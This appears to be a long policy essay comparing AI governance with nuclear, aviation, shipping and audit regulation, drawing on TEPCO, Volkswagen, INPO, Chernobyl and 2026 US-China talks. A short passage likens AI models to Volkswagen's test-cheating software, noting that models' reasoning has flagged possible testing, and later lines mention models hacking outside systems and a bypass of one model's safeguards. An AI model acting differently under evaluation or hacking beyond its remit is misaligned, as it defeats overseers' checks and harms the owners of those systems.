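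In 1993 a Japanese government panel was considering whether nuclear plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, and officials asked the power companies to draft the reasons for not doing so. The Fukushima plant lost power for days in 2011. In 2000 an inspector who had worked for a contractor told the regulator that TEPCO, the plant's operator, had hidden cracks in its reactors. The regulator gave TEPCO his name and took two years to make the matter public. TEPCO eventually admitted falsifying records and had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

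TEPCO's handling of the tsunami estimate is harder to judge than its false records. Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives in March 2025, after lower courts had found the seismologists' warning too uncertain to require a shutdown. But a company can act on an uncertain warning without closing the plant, for instance by moving backup generators uphill. Another company had built its Onagawa plant on higher ground decades earlier, at the urging of one of its engineers. Onagawa was closer to the earthquake, but its reactors shut down safely. Both companies had the same regulator, so the difference came from inside the companies.

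In 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with an agency outside the industry ministry and restricted the new agency's staff from moving back to bodies that promote nuclear power.

### Volkswagen's software for passing the test

Volkswagen cheated in a way that even an independent inspector could miss. From 2008 it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the speed pattern and a steering wheel that didn't move. The cars ran their pollution controls fully during a test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

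Volkswagen's diesel cars kept passing regulators' laboratory emissions tests. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the excess emissions in 2014 by fitting portable instruments to a few diesels and driving them on ordinary roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software used to cheat the tests. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

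An AI model might also behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, even if nobody planned it. Evaluators have already seen models' written reasoning include statements that they might be in a test. The remedy for Volkswagen's cheating was to measure emissions on the road. AI evaluators can similarly study records of ordinary use, though these won't include the most dangerous situations.

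### How American reactor owners inspect one another

American reactor owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the standard study of it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the owners' belief that another accident at any plant could end the whole industry, even if every other owner ran its plants well.

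INPO sends a team of around 20 people to each plant about every two years. Many are experienced staff from other companies' reactors. They spend roughly two weeks watching operators, checking maintenance and interviewing managers, and they compare the plant with the best practice they know. INPO is judging how well the plant is run, whereas a government inspector mostly checks that it complies with its licence. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

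INPO doesn't publish its plant ratings, but it shares them with the chief executives at a yearly meeting. An executive whose plant does badly sits among peers who know its rating and know that his plant could ruin theirs. The insurer that the owners set up, which requires INPO membership, also uses the ratings when it sets premiums.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strength and limits of this system. INPO's teams had criticised the plant for years, but its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, had done little in response. In March 1987 the NRC received a tip that operators were sleeping in the control room. Within days it investigated and ordered the plant to shut down, although no reactor accident had occurred.

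The company's recovery plan focused on the operators, but INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company in January 1988 that the real problem was its senior management. The chief executive and the president both left within months, and the plant didn't restart until 1989. INPO could explain what was wrong with the company better than the NRC could, but its criticism had little effect until the NRC closed the plant.

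An example with invented numbers shows why the owners needed this backing. Suppose a shortcut saves a reactor owner $100 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would cost that owner $5 billion and nine other owners $2 billion each. The added risk costs the owner an expected $50 million, so the shortcut is still profitable. It costs the other nine an expected $180 million in total, so they have good reason to send inspectors.

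Changing the owner's mind requires an added expected penalty of more than $50 million. If inspectors detect the shortcut one time in four, the penalty has to exceed $200 million. Embarrassment and a higher insurance premium may amount to far less than that. But the owner of a reactor that earns $1 million a day would lose $200 million in less than seven months of closure, and Peach Bottom was closed for two years.

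After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical makers adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members and found that members were not reducing their pollution any faster, and appeared to be reducing it more slowly. At that time the programme relied on peer pressure, with no outside inspections and no real punishment for members who ignored the code.

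Even with a strong regulator, INPO has missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The damage took years to develop, and neither INPO nor the NRC's resident inspectors caught it. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the owner delay it for several weeks. The NRC's inspector general found that concern for the owner's finances had strongly influenced that decision.

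Peer inspection also keeps information from the public. When a consumer group asked for INPO reports that the NRC held, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them confidential. Secrecy encourages plant staff to speak openly, but when bad news about one company would hurt them all, they all have a reason to hide it. Japan's reactor owners were in the same position, and they lobbied together against stricter rules through their trade federation.

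### Are AI companies hostages of each other?

The management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj applied Rees's idea to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026). He says the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and that the nuclear industry offers a blueprint for regulating themselves. He still considers government rules essential, but thinks the companies could act sooner.

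Reactor owners and AI developers do share a fear that one firm's accident would bring public anger and strict rules down on all of them. In other ways their positions differ:

| | American reactor owners after 1979 | Frontier developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Mostly local monopolies with captive customers | Direct rivals for customers, staff and investors |
| What visiting inspectors could learn | How to run a similar machine | Trade secrets worth billions |
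| Standard to inspect against | Known good practice | Little agreement on what makes a model safe |
| Insurance | Compulsory, with INPO membership a condition of some cover | Not compulsory |
| Power to stop a dangerous operation | The NRC can close a plant | The EU can remove a model from its market, but no American regulator has a clear legal power to do so |

Competition may be the largest obstacle. Households in Philadelphia couldn't switch to a safer electricity company, so other reactor owners lost no customers by helping Peach Bottom improve. An AI developer that helps a rival fix its safety problems may lose customers to it. Bhardwaj himself writes that if one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, "others may feel compelled to follow". A reckless reactor owner put no such pressure on the others, who had reason to intervene instead.

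Some of these differences could shrink. Developers could agree to inspect only security and the containment of models in training, where good practice is clearer and a weakness at one company often exists at another. Visiting engineers could work for a separate institute and wait a year or two before joining a competitor. There are only a handful of leading companies, so their chief executives could easily meet to compare ratings. This cooperation might need an exemption from antitrust law, as agreements under a shared-liability scheme would.

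Bhardwaj's blueprint would still need something to fill the NRC's role. The White House has shown that it can intervene without a licensing law. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that fears about hacking led it to improvise regulation twice in the summer of 2026, over models from Anthropic and then OpenAI. But reactor owners knew what the NRC could do to them and roughly what would lead it to act. An AI company can't predict whether officials will improvise again, so the threat gives it less reason to listen to its peers than reactor owners had.

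The White House accord of September 2026 instead relies mainly on controls within each company. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu. On the day the companies signed, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI had the same weakness as Boeing, where employees noticed the danger and managers could ignore them. One of the accord's four layers is an internal team of checkers, which would help only if it could report its concerns to someone those managers don't control.

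Insiders also exposed the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom and TEPCO's hidden cracks. Laws that protect employees who report problems, as California's AI law does, may therefore expose more shortcuts than additional scheduled inspections would. The regulator must keep these employees' names secret, which Japan's regulator failed to do.

### The dispute over an industry-funded standards body

Several proposals would let AI companies, under government supervision, write rules that bind all of them. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, takes the model from finance. He argues that competition prevents each company from being careful alone, and cites Anthropic's decision to drop a unilateral safety commitment. With a binding rule, companies could no longer use competition as an excuse, because their rivals would have to follow the rule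 too.

Google has backed a similar body since June. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes an independent organization with industry support and federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. Demis Hassabis's proposal in July went further, since its pre-release reviews would eventually become compulsory. An essay in City Journal defends self-regulation more generally, arguing that it is the approach most likely to produce sensible rules when there is so little agreement on AI policy.

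Critics worry about who would fund and staff such a body. The Council on Foreign Relations article likens industry-funded evaluators to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator on which Hassabis modeled his plan, tries to prevent such conflicts of interest by giving public representatives more board seats than the industry. The article warns of "composition drift", in which those representatives acquire interests of their own and the board gradually stops putting the public first.

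FINRA's history supports some of this concern. Bernard Madoff, whose $65 billion investment fraud collapsed in 2008, had helped govern FINRA's predecessor. Its examiners visited his firm for years without discovering the fraud, although the part of the business where it took place was mostly outside their authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency whose budget Congress sets, also missed the fraud, even after an outside analyst sent it detailed warnings.

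A Brookings article calls Hassabis's proposal "obviously self-serving" but accepts that standards could serve the public if governments made them cover more than the companies' own concerns. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, also wants more than self-regulation (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*).

A government-funded regulator would solve the payment problem but could still lack expertise. Tech Policy Press points out that real enforcement is impossible if the only people able to audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. Lack of expertise is how the FAA came to depend on Boeing's engineers and Japan's nuclear regulator on TEPCO's. An AI regulator that can't pay competitive salaries will probably end up delegating certification to companies, whatever the law calls it. It would then need to choose the company employees who act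 for it, talk to them without their managers present, and repeat some of their tests.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors from outside both the companies and the government might supply some of that expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market of private auditors with secure access to confidential information. They would check whether a developer's claims are true and whether its practices meet accepted standards. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its computer security and how its managers make safety decisions. Like an on-site examiner, such an auditor could have looked into OpenAI's test environment before July 2026.

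Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they justify. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, which the proposal wants leading developers to reach soon, auditors get more confidential access and look more broadly at the organization. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

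An auditor has a reason to go easy on a company that chooses and pays it. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts.

Good experimental evidence suggests that changing who pays auditors makes a difference. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year trial at 473 plants. At some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements.

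Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The trial changed several things together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Judging whether a model is safe is also far harder than measuring smoke, but that should make auditors' independence more important for AI, because nobody can quickly check a lenient judgement by repeating a measurement.

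Brundage and colleagues recommend several safeguards to keep auditors independent. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard contracts would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit.

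Governments would also set up an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created to supervise accountants after Enron. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. In 2023 the accounting board's inspectors judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits they examined, although the inspectors select audits partly by looking for likely problems.

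Under the White House accord, by contrast, a developer hires its own auditor, and no outside body supervises the work. Even a well-paid and independent auditor would depend on what the developer chose to hand over, because methods for ruling out deception don't exist yet. A developer could leave its most worrying result out of the file, as Boeing did with its ten-second simulator test.

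## Whether national rules can contain a harm that crosses borders

Inspectors and auditors can check only companies that a government requires to cooperate. Even if one country licensed its AI developers strictly or banned the most powerful systems, a careless developer abroad could still cause a catastrophe that reached that country. AI may be a weakest-link risk, meaning that the country with the laxest rules could endanger all the others. Nuclear power, aviation and shipping have all faced a version of this problem and dealt with it in very different ways.

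### What Chernobyl's neighbours could do

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening.

Because of the fallout, Britain restricted the sale of sheep from nearly 10,000 farms and didn't lift the last restrictions until 2012. British taxpayers compensated the farmers, because the Soviet Union never paid other countries for the damage. It had paid Canada C$3 million after a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite broke up over Canadian territory in 1978, but a treaty covered damage from space objects, and the Soviet Union had joined no equivalent treaty on reactor accidents. Lawyers thought claims had little chance, partly because it had also never accepted the compulsory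 jurisdiction of the World Court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say*. Several governments reserved the right to claim, but none brought a case.

Within five months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on two treaties. One requires a country to warn others of an accident that could spread significant radioactivity abroad, and the other arranges emergency help. In 1988 governments linked the two existing systems of nuclear liability, so that victims in one group of countries could claim for an accident in the other. In 1994 they adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety to make reactors safer, which the earlier agreements had not done.

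### A treaty that relies on peer review

Countries that join the Convention on Nuclear Safety promise, among other things, to have a nuclear safety law, a regulator with enough money and staff, and emergency plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that runs the treaty's secretariat, describes the review process in *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*. About every three years, each country writes a report on how it meets its obligations. The other countries send written questions, and then they all meet in Vienna to discuss the reports in groups.

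The IAEA calls this treaty an "incentive" convention with a "non-coercive" review. NTI, an American nuclear security organization, notes that the treaty has no verification provisions, so reviewers rely on what each government chooses to report. Each review group also agrees on its conclusions by consensus, which makes it hard to criticize a country that objects.

Participation in the Convention on Nuclear Safety is incomplete but better than one might expect. According to its *Summary Report* (2026), 11 of the 98 parties missed the April 2026 meeting and 13 filed no report. None of those countries has a nuclear power plant. The parties answered all but 79 of 5,481 written questions. More worryingly, China filed its report late, and Iran, which has a power reactor at Bushehr, hasn't joined.

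The larger weakness is that nothing happens to a country that breaks its promises. The convention requires an effective separation between the regulator and any body that promotes nuclear power. Japan joined in the 1990s and took part in the reviews, yet its regulator still belonged to the industry ministry when the tsunami hit Fukushima in 2011. Switzerland later proposed an amendment requiring new reactors to be designed to prevent long-term contamination of the surrounding land. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the parties adopted the principle in a declaration that isn't legally binding.

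The European Union got stronger results by offering membership. It required Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria to close their oldest Soviet-designed reactors as a condition of joining, and helped pay for the work. Lithuania had two reactors of the same basic type as Chernobyl's. They supplied most of its electricity, but it shut the last one in 2009.

### How aviation makes foreign regulators do their job

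Aviation routinely uses the same kind of incentive. Under a 1944 treaty, countries accept each other's aircraft and pilot certificates as long as these meet minimum international standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes the standards but can't fine anyone or ground an aircraft. Other governments press countries to meet them in three ways.

ICAO audits each country's aviation regulator rather than its airlines. Auditors check whether the country has adequate laws and enough qualified inspectors, licenses airlines properly, and routinely fixes the problems it finds. If they find an immediate danger that the country doesn't quickly correct, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

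The FAA began rating foreign regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. A country that meets ICAO's standards gets a Category 1 rating. Airlines from a country that falls short, rated Category 2, can keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection but can't add any. Mexico spent 28 months in Category 2 from May 2021, during which American airlines could expand on routes where their Mexican competitors couldn't.

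The EU bans unsafe airlines and publishes their names. In January 2004 an Egyptian charter jet crashed into the Red Sea, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists who didn't know that Switzerland had already barred the airline. The EU's common list followed in 2006, and by 2025 it named about 170 airlines. Most are on it because the EU doesn't trust the regulator that oversees them. Even a careful airline can therefore be banned because its regulator is weak, which gives it a reason to lobby for a better one.

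Thailand shows how these measures work together:

1. In January 2015, ICAO's auditors found serious flaws in how Thai officials certified airlines.
2. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in June ICAO published its concern.
3. In December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2.
4. Thailand replaced its regulator with a new authority, which examined the airlines again. ICAO lifted its warning in October 2017, but the FAA waited until April 2025 to restore Category 1.

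Nobody invaded Thailand's sovereignty or proved that a particular aircraft was unsafe. Thai airlines wanted to fly abroad, and other countries could refuse them.

Banning foreign airlines fails to make them safer when they have little to lose. The EU has banned every airline certified in the Democratic Republic of the Congo since 2006, and they are still on the list because many of them fly mainly within the country and never needed European airports. The ban does still keep their aircraft out of Europe. Banning a foreign AI model doesn't provide the same protection, because the model can still attack computers in the country that banned it.

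### Shipowners who choose their regulator

A shipowner can choose which country's rules to follow. The country where a ship is registered is responsible for its safety, and many countries register ships whose owners have no other connection to the country. Critics call these registrations flags of convenience. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's merchant fleet by capacity, although few of the owners live there. A registry earns fees from each ship it attracts, so it has a reason to make its rules cheap to follow.

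In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. France suffered the damage but hadn't regulated the ship. European governments responded by agreeing in 1982 to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Their inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it, and can ban a ship they have detained repeatedly. They also rank countries of registration by how often their ships fail inspection, and inspect ships from badly ranked countries more often.

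Shipowners who use a poorly ranked flag therefore lose time in port, and a registry with a good record attracts customers. Liberia is now among the better-ranked flags, so a country that profits from foreign shipowners can still run a decent registry if its customers need access to strict ports.

The exception is the "shadow fleet" of ageing tankers that carry sanctioned oil. They avoid European ports but still sail past European coasts. In December 2024 Finland boarded the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands and suspected of cutting undersea cables with its anchor. A Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case in October 2025 because the damage had happened outside Finland's territorial waters. A country would face much the same difficulty with an AI developer that sells nothing there but could still harm it.

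Developers can't change countries as easily as shipowners can, because they need specialist staff, a lot of electricity and huge data centres. But a company could keep its headquarters in one country and train its models in another with weaker rules.

### What governments could withhold from an AI developer

AI has three possible equivalents of an airport or a port:

| What a government could withhold | Who controls it now | How a developer could get round it |
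|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands | Smuggled or home-made chips, or methods that need fewer of them |
| Cloud computing | Mostly large American companies | Data centres in other countries, or a front company as the customer |
| Customers in a large market | The EU, the United States and China | Selling elsewhere, giving the model away or working for a government |

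Chips look like the most promising thing to control. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many of the steps in making them are each done by only one to three companies, whereas the goods that governments control because of their use in nuclear programmes each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The largest training runs also need enormous, visible buildings. Belfield estimates that a run in 2030 might use 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's did and need five gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people.

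But chip controls become less effective as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. Chip controls can delay a careless developer and keep it behind the leaders, but they can't permanently prevent it from reaching a given level of ability.

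The threat of losing access to a market deters a developer from taking a shortcut only if the market is worth more to it than the shortcut. A developer that earns a hypothetical $4 billion a year in profit from European customers would comply with European safety rules if doing so cost it $1 billion. If it earned only $500 million there, it would make more money by leaving Europe and keeping the shortcut. A laboratory that works for its own government's army has no European profit to lose.

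None of these controls work on openly released models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train, remove its safeguards and pass it on. China's policy on open models is unsettled. In July 2026 Xi Jinping presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI, but Chinese officials were also discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, according to Quartz (2026). The United States, meanwhile, was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Neither measure would remove copies that people had already downloaded.

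### The export controls on Anthropic's models

A model that stays on its developer's servers is much easier to withdraw, as the US government showed in June 2026. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the company received an export control order on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were inside or outside the United States. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

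The order didn't explain the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. It said that in the demonstration it had reviewed, the model found only a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

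Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reported. According to DW, the department lifted the controls on both models the following week, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

This withdrawal was faster than any car recall and reached customers worldwide. But only the American government could have ordered it so easily. The EU can take a model off its own market but can't switch it off in the country where it runs. The episode also gave foreign governments and companies a reason to prefer models they can download, since Washington can't switch those off.

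### Proposals for an international AI agency

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" usually have in mind the agency's inspectors, who account for uranium and plutonium to check that countries aren't secretly diverting them to weapons. These inspectors don't enforce reactor safety, which the IAEA promotes through advice, voluntary missions and the peer reviews described above. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's safety work would therefore have little power over a careless developer.

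Belfield's International AI Agency would share the benefits of research, help countries adopt similar rules and eventually check that they enforce them, including by auditing data centres. The main objection is that inspectors can't count software the way they count uranium, so Belfield would have them monitor chips instead. In one method, an inspector sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers too slowly may be busy with an undeclared training run. The method can't find undeclared data centres, but if a declared one had diverted 5% of its chips, challenging 100 at random would have a 99% chance of including at least one diverted chip. If it had diverted 1%, the chance would fall to 63%.

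To make countries join, Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. This is the closest match to the FAA's ratings. The agreement depends on the few countries that make the chips agreeing to withhold them. Belfield says the case would also be much weaker if developers found more efficient methods or could spread training across many small sites.

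In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed another version of the aviation model. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, and its members would refuse imports produced using AI from an uncertified country. This could put enormous pressure on countries to meet the standards, but customs officers would have to know which AI had helped to design or make each product, which is much harder than inspecting a ship.

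Another proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Participating countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together restrict supplies to countries outside the group. Hatz, who reviews this literature, explains that such arrangements risk creating a club of advanced countries that decides what other countries may have. People have long made the same complaint about the nuclear order.

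Belfield also considers a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together and seek agreements with rivals only at the end. This would leave fewer competing developers in the participating countries. But China might try harder to catch up if it saw the project as an attempt to dominate it.

In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. By 1968, each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb, and governments agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that a comparable AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would look like.

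All 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with a first report from an independent scientific panel (Brookings, 2026). The Dialogue gives small countries a voice they wouldn't have in a chip-makers' club, but it can't inspect a developer or stop a model.

### Whether China is the lax country

China's rules for AI developers are in some ways stricter than America's, although American arguments about foreign developers usually assume that China would be the one to cut corners. Since 2023, China has required companies to register generative models that could influence public opinion and pass a security assessment before releasing them to the public (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*), while American federal law requires neither.

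The Chinese assessment mainly concerns the content a model produces, though. It checks, for instance, whether that content upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and respects individual rights. A model could pass and still be able to help with a biological weapon. The Chinese government recognizes larger dangers. Its 2025 emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidance also discusses weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

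Zhang and colleagues want China to require frontier safety policies, which resemble the safety frameworks that large developers must publish under California's law. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published a template for such policies. It sets "yellow lines", where a developer should add protections, and "red lines", beyond which the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

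Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models' ability to hack and to copy themselves, but it hasn't published the results, so foreigners can't tell how careful it is. American companies also decide how much of their evidence outsiders may see, so foreigners have a similar problem with them.

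So the two countries' written rules are converging, which should make an agreement easier to write, though it wouldn't help anyone check compliance.

### The talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings. The next official talks devoted to AI came in September 2026, the first of President Trump's second term. Chen (2026) reported beforehand in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side.

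Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). It wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The treaty that followed Chernobyl at least defines when a country must warn others. Without a similar rule for AI, a government embarrassed by an escaped model could decide to keep quiet, as Moscow did in 1986.

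Rivalry makes such rules hard to agree on. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, warned that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue, but thought that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident made regular communication more important. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

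Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that American labs must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), China can buy nothing more advanced than Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip, and has ordered few of those while it builds up its own chip industry.

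Thailand and Mexico knew that they could regain the FAA's Category 1 rating by improving their regulators. China can't get better chips by regulating its AI developers more strictly, because the United States also uses chip controls to stay ahead of it. The controls give China a reason to make its own chips but no reason to adopt stricter safety rules. To use chips the way aviation regulators use access to airports, the United States would have to be willing to sell its best chips to a rival that met the standard.

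## What preventing a catastrophe is worth and what strict rules cost

A government that could enforce strict AI rules would still have to decide whether they were worth the cost. When American agencies write a major safety rule, they estimate how many deaths it would prevent and multiply that number by the value of a statistical life, the sum a government counts as the benefit of preventing one expected death. They then compare the result with the cost of complying.

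### How officials value a small risk

The value of a statistical life comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $5 million, as the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* explains. American agencies estimate the value mainly from how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs.

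The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, updated in March 2026, sets the value at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. This is equivalent to paying $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. The U.S. Coast Guard tells its economists that such a figure doesn't put a price on any particular person, and that these calculations shouldn't be the only test of whether a rule is justified.

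### What the Ford memo really said

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from a Ford Motor Company memo of 1973 on fuel leaks and fires. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduces the figures:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
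| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.53 million** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.50 million** |

Ford did this sum in a memo meant to persuade NHTSA, the car safety regulator, to drop a proposed rule, as the law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The usual story is that Ford used it to decide that paying victims' families would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. But the memo dealt with leaks after a car rolls over, and it covered American cars in general, as the legal blog Overlawyered notes in summarizing Schwartz's findings. The $200,000 was NHTSA's own estimate of what a death cost society, mostly in lost earnings, not what Ford expected to pay in court.

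Ford still deserved blame for selling the Pinto without cheap improvements that its engineers had considered, after its own crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable. But the memo shows how a company argued against a rule, and officials used the same method.

The result depended heavily on the value assigned to a life. The benefits would have equalled the costs at about $690,000 per death, or around $5 million in today's money. That is roughly a third of the current official value, so the same rule would probably pass a cost-benefit test easily now.

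### Whose deaths count

By this method, the United States should be willing to pay up to about $483 billion to eliminate a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 340 million Americans. That chance amounts to 34,000 expected deaths, valued at $14.2 million each.

The $483 billion covers only about 4% of the people who would die if the catastrophe killed everyone. Applying the American value per person to all eight billion people would give $11.4 trillion. Economists normally use lower values for poorer countries, because the method is based on what people can afford to pay, so a worldwide total would be below $11.4 trillion but still far above $483 billion.

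American guidance on counting deaths abroad has changed twice since 2023. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the budget office's instructions for these analyses, let agencies count some effects on noncitizens living abroad, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, issued in January 2025, the White House ordered officials to revoke that version and bring back the one from 2003. Under the 2003 version, the analysis should focus on American citizens and residents, and agencies report any effects abroad separately.

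Discounting gives little weight to later generations. The 2003 circular's standard discount rates are 3% and 7% a year. At 7%, preventing a death a century from now is worth about 1/870 as much as preventing one today, and at 3% about 1/19. Agencies may add a calculation with a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. People who would never be born because of an extinction aren't counted, since nobody can ask what they would pay.

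Agencies may also leave highly uncertain harms out of their totals, which in effect values those harms at zero. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) tells agencies not to put a dollar value on the damage from greenhouse gases, because the uncertainties are too great, and to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. The memo applies only to greenhouse gases, but an official could make the same argument about AI, where the uncertainties are larger.

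The administration has been more willing to accept unquantified benefits when they come from removing rules. In October 2025, its regulatory review office said that agencies need not quantify certain benefits of deregulation, such as "increases in the scope of private freedom". Stuart Shapiro, a former analyst in that office, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) that this may end a norm that presidents of both parties had respected since Reagan. Cost-benefit analysis can support strong rules against catastrophe, but the current government may not use it that way.

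### The case for spending hundreds of billions

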